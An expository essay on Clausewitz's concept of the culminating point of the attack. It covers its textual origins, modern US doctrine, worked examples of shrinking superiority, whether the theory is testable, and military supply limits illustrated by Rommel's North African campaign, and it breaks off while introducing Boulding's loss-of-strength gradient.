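# The culminating point of the attack and the limits of expansion

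## What Clausewitz meant by the culminating point

In military theory, the culminating point of the attack is the stage of an offensive at which the attacker has just enough strength left to defend what it has taken. An attacker that continues past it risks a counterattack it cannot withstand. The Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz named the concept and gave it its classic statement in *On War*, which his widow published in 1832. He called the same limit across a whole campaign or war the culminating point of victory, the stage at which following up a victory stops improving the victor's position. Military staffs still use a somewhat different form of the idea. Economists and political scientists have asked a similar question about states and firms, which also need resources to keep what they acquire.

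### The author and his unfinished book

Clausewitz had seen one of Napoleon's great offensives succeed and another fail. He entered the Prussian army in 1792, fought the French on the Rhine in 1793 and 1794, and later studied in Berlin under Gerhard von Scharnhorst, the military reformer who became his patron. In 1806 Napoleon overran Prussia within weeks, and Clausewitz, then aide-de-camp to a Prussian prince, went to France as a wounded prisoner. In 1812, when Prussia had to supply troops for Napoleon's invasion of Russia, he joined the Russian service and took part in the campaign that ruined the French army. According to a memoir by J. J. Graham, who translated *On War* into English, Clausewitz also helped negotiate the convention of Tauroggen, by which the Prussian general Yorck withdrew his corps from Napoleon's forces.

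Clausewitz began writing down his views on strategy in 1816, in short, loosely connected essays, and found time to expand them after 1818 as director of the war academy in Berlin. A posting to the artillery stopped the work in 1830. He sealed his papers in labelled packets and died in November 1831 before he could return to them. His widow, Marie von Clausewitz, wrote in her preface that the papers were published without a word added or erased.

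In a notice dated 10 July 1827, Clausewitz described the first six of the eight books of *On War* as a mass still without form, and said he had only sketches of the chapters for the seventh, on the attack. In an undated memorandum, apparently written later, he said he had thrown the subjects of Book VII together in haste and regarded only the first chapter of Book I as complete. Yet he was much surer of the claim that every attack becomes weaker as it progresses than of his exposition of the subject. The same memorandum lists that claim among the propositions he thought evident without any difficulty.

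Book VII is a draft. Its fourth chapter, on the decreasing force of the attack, is mostly a numbered list and ends with examples it does not explain: the French in Russia, the French in Spain, and the Allies in France. The fifth, which defines the culminating point, takes up about a page and breaks off without resolving a difficulty. If defence is the stronger form of war, an attacker strong enough to advance should always be strong enough to stop and defend, so it is unclear how an attack could go too far. A note in the manuscript refers to an essay, "On the Culminating Point of Victory". The editors found an essay with that title in an envelope of miscellaneous papers, took it for a revision of the sketched chapter, and printed it at the end of Book VII, where some editions number it as chapter 22. The definition and most of the argument for it therefore come from separate texts, which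 Clausewitz did not live to combine.

### Attack, defence and superiority

Both texts use terms that Clausewitz introduced earlier in the book. He calls the attacker's aim positive because the attacker wants to take something, usually territory, and the defender's aim negative because the defender wants to keep what it has. He holds that defence has the weaker aim but is the stronger form of war, by which he means that an army can hold off an opponent it could not have attacked successfully. An army that wanted nothing new would therefore always defend, and armies accept the disadvantages of attacking because defence alone wins them nothing.

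Clausewitz traces the strength of defence to four sources: the use of the ground, a prepared theatre of war, the support of the population, and the advantage of waiting. Waiting helps because the side that has to move first often lacks the resolution to do so, and whole campaigns have passed without a result for that reason. A theatre of war is the part of the fighting area in which one army conducts its campaign more or less independently of the others. A defender at home already has fortresses, stores and friendly roads there, while an invader has to make a theatre for itself in hostile country and can count as its own only the ground its troops hold. Supplies, reinforcements and orders reach the invader from home along its line of communication, which is also its route of retreat.

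Attack and defence are always mixed. An advancing army has to rest and to protect the country behind it, and both are forms of defence. Clausewitz calls this defensive element the attack's "original sin, its seed of mortality". He compares an invader resting far from its supplies, in a position it has groped its way into, to a bird on a tree. Every attack that does not produce a peace must also end in a defence, so a commander judging an attack's worth has to consider how good that last defence will be.

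The argument also depends on the idea of superiority, which older translations often render as "preponderance". Clausewitz holds that victory comes from the greater sum of physical and moral strength. He uses "moral" in an older sense that covers courage, confidence, the spirit of the troops and the will of the government behind them. Superiority is relative, so any loss to one side counts as a gain to the other. An attacking army can therefore shrink every day and still increase its superiority if the enemy is shrinking faster. Clausewitz accepts that this can happen but thinks it rare, partly because a commander often has to compare only the forces at the front or at the decisive points, rather than everything the two sides have in the field.

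Clausewitz gives no common unit for measuring courage and numbers of battalions. So many factors matter that it is often hard to say which of two opponents is ahead, and then, he writes, "all hangs on the silken thread of imagination". This is a weakness if the theory is meant to make predictions. A commander can use the concept to decide what to compare, but he has to rely on his own judgment to measure it.

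### The definition and three points that it is easy to confuse

The fifth chapter compares an attack to a purchase. The attacker gives up military strength immediately in exchange for advantages that will be useful later, in the peace negotiations. The attack achieves its object if the attacker still has some superiority when peace comes. A few attacks have led directly to peace, but according to Clausewitz most lead only to the culminating point, where the attacker has only enough strength left to defend itself while it waits for peace. If it goes further, the balance shifts against it, and the violence of the reaction is "commonly much greater than the force of the blow".

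Clausewitz's definition of the culminating point includes the wait for peace. An attacker that stops at this point can keep its gains until the enemy comes to terms, though it has not yet won the war. Suppose an army can hold its new line for only a month, but the enemy will not negotiate before spring. By Clausewitz's test, that army has already gone too far, even if nobody is attacking it yet.

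An imaginary campaign helps distinguish the culminating point from two other moments. The invented figures below put each side's physical and moral strength on a single scale, which no real staff could do, and assume that an invader who halts needs about equal strength to hold its ground.

| Moment in the campaign | Attacker | Defender | Attacker's superiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the invasion | 100 | 80 | 20 |
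| After the first victory | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| Halfway to the capital | 75 | 55 | 20 |
| Before the capital | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Beyond the capital | 50 | 70 | −20 |

The attacker's superiority is greatest just after the first victory and falls with every march. For a good while the attacker can still halt at any time and keep what it has taken. By the time it is outside the capital, it can only just do this, and Clausewitz calls this moment the culminating point. The enemy drives the attacker back after that, perhaps weeks later and many miles further on.

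The culminating point falls between the attacker's peak of superiority and its defeat, though people often confuse it with one or the other. Dating it to the peak would make nearly every successful invasion overextended from its first week. The concept would be useless to a commander if it meant the defeat itself, because he would learn of it from the enemy's counterattack. An army can cross the culminating point on an ordinary day's march without any visible sign, whereas a retreat is a visible event. The distance between the culminating point and the retreat can also vary a good deal. Clausewitz remarks that the culminating point sometimes lies so close to the start that a won battle yields nothing except a rise in the winner's moral superiority.

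Clausewitz is not quite consistent about where the culminating point lies. In the same short chapter he says that the advance must continue until superiority is exhausted, which would put the limit at equal strength. But if defence is the stronger form of war, an army at equal strength should be able to more than hold its position, and the point where it can only just hold would come later, after it had become the weaker side. The two points coincide only if an invader who halts gets little of the usual benefit of defending. Clausewitz argues in the essay found among his papers that the halted invader does get little, since he keeps the use of the ground but loses most of the other advantages. If that argument is wrong, attackers should be able to advance further than Clausewitz allows.

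### Why a commander lets superiority fall

Clausewitz argues that an attacker can have reason to keep advancing even as its superiority shrinks. His essay raises the objection that it would be wiser to stop at the peak, and he answers that superiority is "only the means, not the end". The end is to subdue the enemy, or at least to take enough territory to make a good peace, and superiority that an army never uses achieves neither. In the invented campaign, an attacker that halts after its first victory has the largest margin it will ever have, but only one battlefield to bargain with. If it goes on to the capital, it uses up the whole margin but negotiates while holding half the country.

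Each step may reduce the attacker's superiority, but the enemy may fall before that superiority is gone. Clausewitz thinks it a mistake not to use the last of it if doing so would bring the enemy down. He expects a commander to know how far his superiority will carry him, and a general who stops too early out of caution also fails this test, because he wastes his good fortune.

How far an attacker should go depends on the kind of war. In his notice of 1827, Clausewitz separated wars that aim to overthrow the enemy from wars that aim only to conquer some territory on the frontier, either to keep or to exchange at the peace. In a limited war, the culminating point is the natural goal of the plan, where the attacker should go over to the defensive. In a war of overthrow, the attacker hopes the enemy will collapse before the attacker's superiority runs out. Clausewitz claims that until Napoleon,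 the victor in every campaign between civilised nations looked for a point of equilibrium and stopped there. Napoleon's campaigns were the first in which superiority led without interruption to the enemy's fall, and Clausewitz expected most future wars to follow the older pattern.

He therefore never says that all attacks culminate short of victory. He says this happens "often, in fact almost universally", so a conqueror who wins outright does not refute him. But this is a claim about frequency, and he does not support it as one. He writes that special examples are unnecessary because the multitude of instances was what led him to look for causes. That may well be how he arrived at the idea, but he gives no count of the campaigns that fit and those that do not.

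### Culmination in current US doctrine

The US Army's 1986 operations manual, FM 100-5, stayed close to Clausewitz. It defined the culminating point as the point where the attacker's strength no longer significantly exceeds the defender's, and warned that an attacker who continues past it risks overextension, counterattack and defeat. Under the broader definition now standard in the US forces, a force culminates when it can no longer continue its form of operations, whether offence or defence.

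The successor to the 1986 manual is FM 3-0, and the Army released its latest edition in March 2025 (Maxwell, 2025, *Army FM 3-0 (March 2025)*). *Depth Theory*, an article by the serving officer Brandt Murphy and his fellow officer Jabari Miller, draws on that edition and its companion volume, ADP 3-0. It describes culmination as the moment when a force can no longer sustain itself and must go over to the defence or risk destruction. It connects culmination with operational reach, the greatest distance and duration over which a force can operate before its combat power begins to decline. A commander who wants to go further has to improve the flow of supplies or move the base forward.

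Clausewitz compares the two sides and asks whether the attacker could still hold its gains. The American definition is about whether one force can continue what it is doing, and the enemy is one of the things that may stop it. It also covers the defender, who culminates when it can no longer defend successfully, whereas Clausewitz applies the culminating point only to the attacker.

An army can have culminated under one definition but not the other. An army with fuel and men for another hundred miles has not culminated in the American sense, but if it could not hold the ground it would reach, it will pass Clausewitz's point on the way. An army that runs out of fuel in front of a beaten enemy has culminated in the American sense, but it may still be far stronger than it needs to be to hold its line, wait for supplies and attack again. Clausewitz knew of such halts, and observed that an attacker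 often regains its strength after a rest and continues the same attack.

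## What an advance gains and what it costs

An army that moves forward changes its own strength and its enemy's at the same time. In his essay on the culminating point of victory, Clausewitz lists seven ways in which an advance strengthens the attacker and five in which it weakens it. He then goes through the list again and asks how each effect changes as the army gets deeper into the country. His answers, in brief:

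| Effect of the advance | Change with distance |
|---|---|
| Gain 1: the enemy's army loses more men than the attacker's | Shrinks if the enemy's army is good, grows if it is poor |
| Gain 2: the enemy loses magazines, depots and bridges | Varies with where the depots happen to be |
| Gain 3: the enemy loses provinces that would have supplied new forces | Grows, but hardly counts until a quarter or a third of the country has fallen |
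| Gain 4: the attacker lives at the enemy's expense | Grows |
| Gain 5: the enemy's internal organisation breaks down | Counts only after a considerable advance |
| Gain 6: the enemy's allies desert it and others join the attacker | Probably grows |
| Gain 7: the enemy loses heart | Probably grows |
| Cost 1: enemy fortresses tie down troops | Generally grows |
| Cost 2: the attacker has to occupy hostile country | Always grows |
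| Cost 3: the attacker moves away from its resources while the enemy falls back on its own | Grows |
| Cost 4: other states come to the enemy's aid | Grows, where it happens at all |
| Cost 5: the enemy fights harder and the victor's side relaxes | Depends on the people, the government and the country |

### The gains

Most of the immediate gain comes from battle. A beaten army usually loses more men than the victor, and Clausewitz thinks the course of its later losses depends mainly on its quality. A good army suffers its worst losses at the moment of defeat and then loses less each day until the balance between the two sides is restored, while a poor one falls apart faster and faster. He wants commanders to learn to tell the two apart, because a general who mistakes a disintegrating army for a sound one will halt just when he should press the attack. Captured stores and bridges also help,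 though Clausewitz thinks that by his own day they mattered far less than the other gains.

Capturing provinces weakens the enemy more slowly. The enemy loses recruits it would have raised there later, but the troops facing the attacker are already in the field. Clausewitz therefore warns commanders against taking up a dangerous position to gain territory. He says the same about living off enemy supplies, but that claim is harder to accept because an army can eat captured grain the day it finds it.

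The enemy's internal organisation breaks down only if the advance is long and the country has the right shape. Provinces that the invader cuts off from the main part of the country soon stop contributing to the war, and Clausewitz compares them to limbs tied off with a ligature. He says only that the last two gains, allies and morale, probably grow.

### The costs

Clausewitz thought that fortresses alone could soon outweigh everything an attacker had gained. An invader has to leave a force at least twice as strong as the garrison at each fortress near its line of communication, and a formal siege of just one major fortress takes a small army. Often half of a garrison had taken no part in the war before. By this reckoning, a fortress with 5,000 defenders can keep 10,000 of the invader's soldiers out of the next battle while occupying only 2,500 of the troops the defender already had in the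 war. The defender may also have been besieging fortresses before its defeat, and can call those troops back to its main army as it retreats.

An army advancing through hostile country must leave garrisons behind and expose its flanks, and distance delays the men and supplies needed to replace its losses. Outside powers may join the war against it. Clausewitz observes that most of the gains and drawbacks of an advance can occur together, but that a defeat either discourages the enemy or rouses it to greater effort. He thinks this alone can make the effects of two similar victories entirely different.

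An attacker's gains and losses also differ in timing, which helps explain why Clausewitz expected the attacker to lose more than it gained. Captured provinces may decide a long war, but they do little for the army at the front in the meantime. Advancing farther weakens that army immediately, because it has to leave troops behind to watch fortresses. Clausewitz does not make this point explicitly, but if it is right, his argument should hold best for campaigns that end within a season or two, before the enemy feels the loss of its provinces.

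Chapter 4 of Book VII has a shorter treatment but a longer list of costs. It names seven causes of weakening:

- occupying the enemy's country
- guarding the country in the army's rear
- losses in action and through sickness
- distance from depots
- sieges and blockades
- relaxation of effort
- the secession of allies

Much of this is the essay's list divided differently. Occupying the country and guarding the rear, for instance, both belong to what the essay calls the hostile theatre of war. But only the chapter includes the attacker's own casualties and sick among the things that weaken the attack. The essay counts battle losses as a gain because the enemy's are usually larger, and it does not list sickness.

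The chapter in turn omits the enemy's greater efforts and the powers that come to its rescue. This makes sense because the chapter lists reductions in the attacker's "absolute power", meaning its own losses, whatever happens to the enemy. If the defender raises 50,000 new troops, the attacker's superiority shrinks but it loses no men. Clausewitz adds that one can reach a net result only by comparing both sides. In his examples, Napoleon's invasions of Austria and Prussia succeeded, as did the Allied invasion of France in 1814, but Napoleon's invasions of Russia and Spain failed.

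### A balance between two rates of loss

The essay concludes that advancing reduces the attacker's superiority "in the generality of cases". Usually both armies weaken, and the outcome depends on which weakens faster.

As an invented example, suppose an attacker with 300,000 men invades a country defended by 200,000. For every 100 km of the advance, the attacker loses 30,000 men and the defender loses 10,000. These losses are net of reinforcements and include troops left behind on guard. Suppose also that the soldiers on both sides are equally good and, as before, that a halted attacker needs strength equal to the defender's. This is the steady defender. A collapsing defender facing the same attacker also starts with 200,000 men but loses 40,000 every 100 km.

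| Distance (km) | Attacker | Steady defender | Superiority over steady defender | Collapsing defender | Superiority over collapsing defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 270,000 | 190,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 | 110,000 |
| 200 | 240,000 | 180,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| 300 | 210,000 | 170,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 130,000 |
| 400 | 180,000 | 160,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 140,000 |
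| 500 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 0 | 0 | 150,000 |

Against the steady defender, the attacker's superiority shrinks by 20,000 men every 100 km, and the attack reaches its culminating point at 500 km. If the defender makes peace at 400 km, the attacker wins with 20,000 men to spare, although it has lost 120,000 on the way. If the defender refuses and the attacker continues to 600 km at the same rates, it will be 20,000 men short. Only the defender's willingness to make peace differs between the two cases. Clausewitz makes the same point about 1812 in Book VIII, writing that the conquest of Moscow and half of Russia was of no value to Napoleon unless it brought him peace.

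The attacker never reaches a culminating point against the collapsing defender. It loses as many men as before, but its superiority grows until the defender has no army left at 500 km.

Let *S* be the attacker's initial superiority in men, and let the attacker lose *a* men per kilometre and the defender *d*. After *x* kilometres, the attacker's superiority is *S* − (*a* − *d*)*x*. If *a* is larger than *d*, this superiority runs out after *S*/(*a* − *d*) kilometres, provided the defender still has an army at that point. If *d* is equal to or larger than *a*, it never runs out.

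The formula measures superiority as the difference between the two armies' numbers, but a staff that used the ratio could judge the same campaign differently. Suppose the attacker loses 20,000 men every 100 km and the defender 15,000. Over 500 km, the attacker's lead falls from 100,000 men to 75,000, but its numbers rise from 1.5 times the defender's to 1.6 times. Both measures always show equality at the same point, but before then they can differ on whether the attacker is gaining or losing superiority.

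Constant loss rates also make the culminating point easier to predict than it would be on Clausewitz's own account. He writes that the danger to an army's flanks grows faster than the distance it covers. Suppose the attacker loses 10,000 men in the first 100 km, 20,000 in the second, and so on up to 50,000 in the fifth, while the defender still loses 10,000 every 100 km. The culminating point is again at 500 km. But after 200 km the attacker's superiority has fallen by only 10,000, and if the attacker's staff projected both sides' losses forward at their average rates so far, it would expect still to be ahead after 1,500 km.

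### What a commander would have to know

The attacker's own numbers are the same against the steady defender and the collapsing one, so a general who counts only his own losses cannot tell whether he is approaching a culminating point or a complete victory. He would also need to know how many men the enemy is losing to battle, capture and desertion, and how many it is gaining from recruits and recalled garrisons.

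Small errors in these estimates matter a great deal. If the attacker loses 30,000 men every 100 km, it culminates at 400 km against a defender losing 5,000, at 500 km against one losing 10,000, and at about 670 km against one losing 15,000. Against a defender losing 25,000 it never culminates, because the defender's army is gone after 800 km, when the attacker still has 60,000 men. Forecasts become less reliable as the two rates get closer. The general would also have to know when the enemy's government will give in, which he cannot work out from troop numbers.

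Clausewitz says a commander must guess, among other things, whether the enemy's army will harden after the first blow or shatter like a Bologna phial, a glass vessel that breaks when scratched.

Vego (2000), in *Operational Overreach and the Culmination Point*, describes how Soviet forces pursued the Germans across southern Russia in early 1943 along a 750-mile front, advancing as much as 435 miles in the south. The Soviet command assumed that the Germans were simply retreating, mistaking a steady defender for a collapsing one. It had no operational reserves and kept worn-down divisions in the fight, and the Germans counterattacked successfully. Vego, a professor at the US Naval War College, also blames supply problems, heavy losses and overconfidence, and he thinks a single cause rarely explains why an army culminates too early or goes too far.

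Vego wants commanders to picture how both sides' combat power will change weeks or months ahead. He concedes that many of the factors cannot be quantified, and that culmination is harder to foresee for a whole campaign than for a single engagement.

### Whether the idea can be proved wrong

One objection to the theory of the culminating point is that it is not clear what evidence could count against it. If an attack fails, one can say that it went past its culminating point, and if it succeeds, one can say that it stopped in time or that the enemy gave way first. One can reach either verdict knowing nothing about the campaign except its outcome.

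The objection is right that the definition is nearly a tautology, since an army that takes more than it can hold is in danger of losing it. But Clausewitz also makes claims that could be false. For example, he says that fortresses and occupation take more troops as an army advances, which a historian could check against garrison returns without knowing who won the war. To test his claim about most cases, a historian could choose campaigns without regard to how they ended and compare the two armies at intervals. If the attacker's superiority rose with distance in more than half of them, Clausewitz would be wrong.

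The best reply to the objection is that the causes can be observed separately from the result. Before the enemy counterattacks, an army already knows how many soldiers it has left behind on guard, how many are sick and how many replacements have arrived. If those figures were good and the attack failed anyway, the failure would need some other explanation.

This reply is only partly convincing, because Clausewitz lists opposite causes without saying how much each matters. The enemy may lose heart or fight harder, and its allies may leave or new ones may arrive. Whatever happens, a historian can find an item on the list to explain it afterwards. To test the theory properly, someone has to say in advance which causes will matter and how much.

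Vego wrote partly in answer to the strategist Colin Gray, who had discounted the usefulness of culminating points. One of his cases that bears on Gray's objection is the German general Erwin Rommel's advance into Egypt. At the start of July 1942, Rommel faced El Alamein with 26 working tanks, exhausted troops and a very long supply line. Late on 3 July he ordered his men to dig in. After several days' rest he attacked again and failed, using up men and equipment that he badly needed for the second battle of El Alamein later that year. The warning signs were present before that attack, so the culminating point is more than a label applied after a defeat. But Vego chose the case knowing how it ended, and he does not count the attackers who were in similar trouble and won.

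Vego's other case is the Franco-Prussian War, which the attacker won. He judges that the Germans reached their culminating point twice without the French noticing. In September 1870, almost half of the German army was besieging Paris and Metz while the French were raising new armies in the south. Metz had surrendered by late October, and the Germans resumed their offensive. By mid-December they again had too few troops to exploit their successes, but the French could not take advantage, and the war ended with the fall of Paris.

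Vego clearly does not use "culmination" to mean defeat. A sceptic could answer that the concept now fits victories as well as defeats, which makes it even harder to refute. The case still has some value because Vego names a cause, the troops tied up in sieges, and the offensive resumed once one of the sieges had ended. This is what we would expect from the first source of lost strength that Clausewitz lists. It also means that superiority need not fall steadily as it does in the invented example, since an attacker can recover some of its lost strength.

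Forecasts are a harder test than history because the forecaster does not know the outcome. Russia Matters' *Has Russia Reached Its ‘Culminating Point’ in Ukraine?* (2022) collects predictions that experts made between March and June of that year. On 14 March the retired American general Ben Hodges said that in about ten days Russia would no longer have the ammunition and manpower to continue its assault. His forecast is well formed because it gives a date and two causes that someone could check.

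Hodges's prediction is still hard to judge. Russia began moving troops away from Kyiv in late March, which fits the prediction, but it then captured nearly all of the rest of the Luhansk region. Whether he was right depends on whether he meant the offensive on several fronts or Russia's ability to attack anywhere. Russia Matters suggests that some of the March forecasts may have used a looser definition than Clausewitz's. Other predictions in the collection are even harder to refute. For example, in June another retired general, Paul Eaton, said the Russians "will culminate" but gave no date.

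Three analysts at the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, predicted more specifically on 28 May that the Russian offensive would probably culminate when the battle of Severodonetsk ended, whichever side held the city, and that Ukraine would then have a chance to counterattack. The city fell in June, the Russian advance slowed over the summer, and in September Ukraine retook much of the Kharkiv region. The forecast was broadly accurate, but one success among so many predictions is weak evidence for the theory behind them.

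*The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026), a weekly analysis by Ivan Torres, is a more careful attempt from the current stage of the same war. It puts the probability that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas has culminated at 80 to 95 per cent. In the previous issue, Torres had published four conditions that would make him lower this estimate, concerning two roads out of the town of Dobropillia, Russia's presence in the town, and the net change of territory in the Donbas. He checked each one for the week of 24 to 30 November and found that none had been met. For example, Russian-held ground was still 1.4 kilometres from the northern road, and Russia had lost a net 7.31 square kilometres in the Donbas, its sixth weekly loss in a row.

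Torres also reports the evidence against his view. Russia gained 7.30 square kilometres on two axes of its main effort, more than twice its recent weekly average, and its losses in the Donbas came from elsewhere. Ukraine gained nothing that week, and the ground had begun to freeze, which makes vehicle attacks easier. He keeps moderate confidence in his view and says that one of his October judgments failed its own test.

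This is much closer to a fair test than a judgment made after a defeat, because Torres said beforehand what would count against him. However, a single quiet week is weak evidence, since an offensive that had only paused might also have produced one. All four conditions also concern the ground Russia holds, so they measure the results of culmination, not causes such as losses and supply. They can show that an offensive has stalled, as the American definition requires, but they give little indication of whether Russia could hold its gains against a strong Ukrainian attack.

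## Supplying an army over distance

Supply is the easiest of Clausewitz's causes to calculate in advance. A staff can count its trucks and measure the road before a campaign starts, but it can only guess whether the enemy will lose heart. Fuel limits how far a truck can deliver anything, and long before that distance, the time each trip takes reduces how much a fleet can deliver.

### What trucks can deliver

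Suppose a truck carries a load *L*, which must include all its fuel, and burns *c* per kilometre. It burns 2*cd* to reach an army at distance *d* and return, so it can deliver *L* − 2*cd*. This falls to zero at a distance of *L*/(2*c*). A truck that carries 3 tonnes and burns half a kilogram per kilometre could deliver something at any distance less than 3,000 km.

Armies supply themselves over much shorter distances than their transport could theoretically cover. *Efficiency of transport on Military Roads*, an essay that starts from figures by the military historian Martin van Creveld, compares the two. Four horses pulling a one-ton wagon could go 560 miles before eating the whole load, but the longest distance in practice is 120 miles. A five-ton lorry of the Second World War loaded only with fuel could drive at least 5,000 miles, yet armies seem unable to support themselves by lorry more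 than about 500 miles from their bases. Fuel cannot be the main reason, because at 1,000 miles such a lorry could still have delivered three of its five tons and driven home.

Distance reduces deliveries more through the time each trip takes than through the fuel the trucks burn. Suppose an army has 1,000 trucks, each carrying 3 tonnes and covering 200 km a day. If the front is 150 km from the base, a round trip takes a day and a half and the fleet delivers 2,000 tonnes a day. At twice the distance, each trip takes twice as long, so the fleet delivers half as much. For a front *d* km away, it delivers 300,000/*d* tonnes a day. If each truck burns half a kilogram of fuel per kilometre, the fleet uses 100 tonnes a day whatever the distance, because each truck still drives 200 km a day.

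| Distance from base (km) | Tonnes carried per day | Tonnes left after fuel | Divisions supplied in battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2,000 | 1,900 | 6.1 |
| 300 | 1,000 | 900 | 2.9 |
| 600 | 500 | 400 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 200 | 0.6 |

The last column assumes that a division in battle uses 312 tonnes a day, a figure from a worked example in a German army supply manual that the essay reproduces. Other estimates were lower. A wartime British assessment, which History Commons reproduces, concluded that the usual figures were "much exaggerated" and that 1,000 tons a day should be enough for at least four German or Italian divisions. At 250 tonnes a day per division, the fleet could supply about a quarter more divisions, but the number would fall with distance in the same way.

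Close to the base the simple rule is too generous, because it ignores loading. The German manual allowed a 14-hour working day and took two hours off it for every loaded trip. By its formula, two columns with a combined load of 60 tonnes could make one delivery a day at 90 km, but to make two they had to stay within 37.5 km. In the manual's example of an army with ten divisions in battle, the front could be only about 70 km from the railhead, the last station that trains could reach. (The example gives the army's own truck columns 7 km of that distance, though the formula applied strictly would give them about 1.)

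Adding trucks increases the supplies delivered until the road is full. British planners in 1941 reckoned on 200 vehicles an hour passing any point, spaced widely in case of air attack, and the essay puts the capacity of such a road at about 2,400 vehicles a day. Beyond that an army needs bigger trucks, a better road or another road. The number of trucks usually limits an army's range, though the essay attributes the limit to road capacity. A full road delivers the same tonnage at 500 miles as at 100, apart from the extra fuel the trucks burn, if the army has five times as many trucks to keep it full.

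### The jeep problem

A truck can travel farther than the fuel it can carry would allow if it lays its own depots along the way. In mathematics, the jeep problem is to find how far it can go by doing this. A ninth-century puzzle collection contains an early version with a camel that eats grain.

Suppose a jeep carries only fuel and can drive a distance of 1 on a full load. With two loads at the base, it first drives out a third of that distance, leaves a third of a load in a depot and returns on the last third. It then sets out with the second load, reaches the depot with two thirds left and refills with the third stored there. From there it can drive a further distance of 1, so the second load extends its range by only a third.

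With three loads, the jeep has to cross the first stretch of desert five times, three times outward and twice back. If that stretch is a fifth of a load long, the crossings use up exactly one load and leave two at the depot, and the jeep continues as before. Moving *n* loads forward takes 2*n* − 1 crossings, so the greatest one-way range is

1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + … + 1/(2*n* − 1).

This sum has no upper limit, but it grows very slowly. The jeep needs 8 loads to double its one-load range, 57 to triple it and 419 to quadruple it. Extending the distance by another one-load range multiplies the fuel needed by about 7.4, so fuel needs rise exponentially with distance. If the jeep also has to come home, it needs 4 loads to reach the distance it could drive one way on a single load.

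Few armies with trucks meet the problem in this form, since they run short of trucks well before the trucks reach the limit of their range. It applies to expeditions that carry all their supplies through country where they can find none. An army that captures a port or repairs a railway can start counting distance again from there.

### North Africa, 1941–42

In February 1941 Hitler sent Rommel to Libya to help the Italians defend the western part of the country. Schreiber (1998), in *Rommel's Desert War*, quotes General von Thoma, who had gone to Libya the previous autumn to study the prospects for a further advance. Thoma concluded that driving the British out of Egypt would take at least four armoured divisions, which was also the most the Axis could keep supplied there. In March Rommel told Franz Halder, the chief of the general staff, that he wanted to conquer Egypt and would need two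 more armoured corps. When Halder asked how he would supply them, Rommel answered, by Halder's own scornful account, that this was Halder's problem.

Rommel attacked at the end of March against orders and reached the Egyptian frontier by 10 April, though the port of Tobruk held out behind him. In November a British offensive threw him back across eastern Libya. This left him close to his supplies and the British far from theirs, and in January 1942 he drove them back more than 250 miles. He attacked again in May and reached El Alamein. The British retreated towards their base, so each of Rommel's successes lengthened his supply line and shortened theirs.

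Rommel's own supply line now ran about 1,300 miles along a single road to Tripoli. Over that distance, the 1,000 trucks in the table would carry 143 tonnes a day and burn 100 of them as fuel, leaving 43 tonnes, enough for about a seventh of a division. If the same trucks loaded at Benghazi, roughly halfway along the road, they would deliver about 186 tonnes, more than four times as much. A port near the front was therefore very valuable to him, provided ships could reach it and unload.

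The capacity of the ports is uncertain. Vannoy, in an account for the Warfare History Network, puts Tripoli's capacity at five cargo ships at a time, or about 45,000 tons a month. The wartime British assessment put the combined capacity of all the ports of eastern Libya at 1,000 tons a day. Together these come to about 75,000 tons a month, but the Axis landed 125,000 tons in June 1941 and 150,000 in April 1942, according to the record that Schreiber prints. The ports must sometimes have handled far more than these estimates.

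Van Creveld argued in *Supplying War* (1977) that the Axis shipped enough supplies to Libya but struggled to move them from the ports to the front. *Some Thoughts on van Creveld's "Supplying War"* (Book and Sword, 2021) summarises his case that British ships and the aircraft on Malta mattered less than the lack of ports and railways. Rommel blamed the Italians, although he had a generous allowance of trucks and fuel. He still did not have enough trucks or spare tyres to supply an invasion of Egypt, since a number of trucks that is generous for 300 km is far too small for 2,000 km.

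Schreiber accepts that van Creveld supported his conclusions well, but still thinks the failure to capture Malta was a critical mistake because it made deliveries unpredictable. Some months from his record give both sides of this argument something to use:

| Month | Tons landed | Share lost at sea | Situation on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1941 | 125,076 | 4% | Rommel near the Egyptian frontier |
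| November 1941 | 30,000 | 62% | British offensive drives him back |
| April 1942 | 150,000 | 0% | Pause before his May offensive |
| June 1942 | 32,300 | 22% | Advance into Egypt |
| July 1942 | 91,500 | 6% | Stopped at El Alamein |
| August 1942 | 51,600 | 34% | Prepares his last attack |
| October 1942 | 46,000 | 44% | British offensive at El Alamein |

From June 1941 to October 1942, the Axis landed about 1.19 million tons and lost about 249,000, or 17 per cent of what it shipped. That average supports van Creveld. But the losses were worst in November 1941 and from August to October 1942, the months around Rommel's two great defeats. Hull, writing for HistoryNet, adds that almost half of Rommel's fuel was sunk in August 1942, a heavier loss than the total tonnage suggests.

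The two explanations are hard to separate because the trucks ran on the same fuel as the tanks. If trucks were the bottleneck, extra cargo would have piled up at the docks. But when the British sank a tanker, they also reduced how far the trucks could drive. Van Creveld is probably right that Rommel could not have supplied a conquest of Egypt even with safe seas, but the sinkings may still have made a considerable difference to when and how badly he lost.

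The sea crossing became the main limit on Axis supply when the fighting moved to Tunisia, where the armies were much nearer to their ports. Hammond (2020), in *The End in North Africa and the Shipping Crisis*, finds that the Allies sank 477 vessels there between December 1942 and May 1943, and that the Axis forces did not receive even their minimum supplies. This does not contradict van Creveld's account of the earlier period, when the journey by road was much longer.

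Other critics question van Creveld's sources. According to *The Influence of Railways on Military Operations in the Russo-German War 1941–1945*, he and other historians followed German accounts of a primitive Soviet railway network, but these accounts do not match the Soviet literature. The criticism concerns a different campaign, but it is a reason to be cautious about any supply history that relies mostly on one side's records.

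The British had the same trouble when they advanced in turn. After their victory at El Alamein they covered 778 miles in 20 days, but Weapons and Warfare describes how the armoured division trying to cut off Rommel's retreat ran out of petrol because rain had bogged down its supply vehicles in the desert. Rommel's men escaped along the paved road.

### Boulding's loss-of-strength gradient

The economist Kenneth Boulding turned this kind of experience into a general model of power in *Conflict and Defense* (1962). *Proximity, maps and conflict* (Pickering, 2012) quotes his summary of it, "the further, the weaker". A country has its full strength, *H*, at home and loses a fixed amount, *s*, with every kilometre, so its strength at distance *d* is *H* − *sd*. Boulding called *s* the loss-of-strength gradient.

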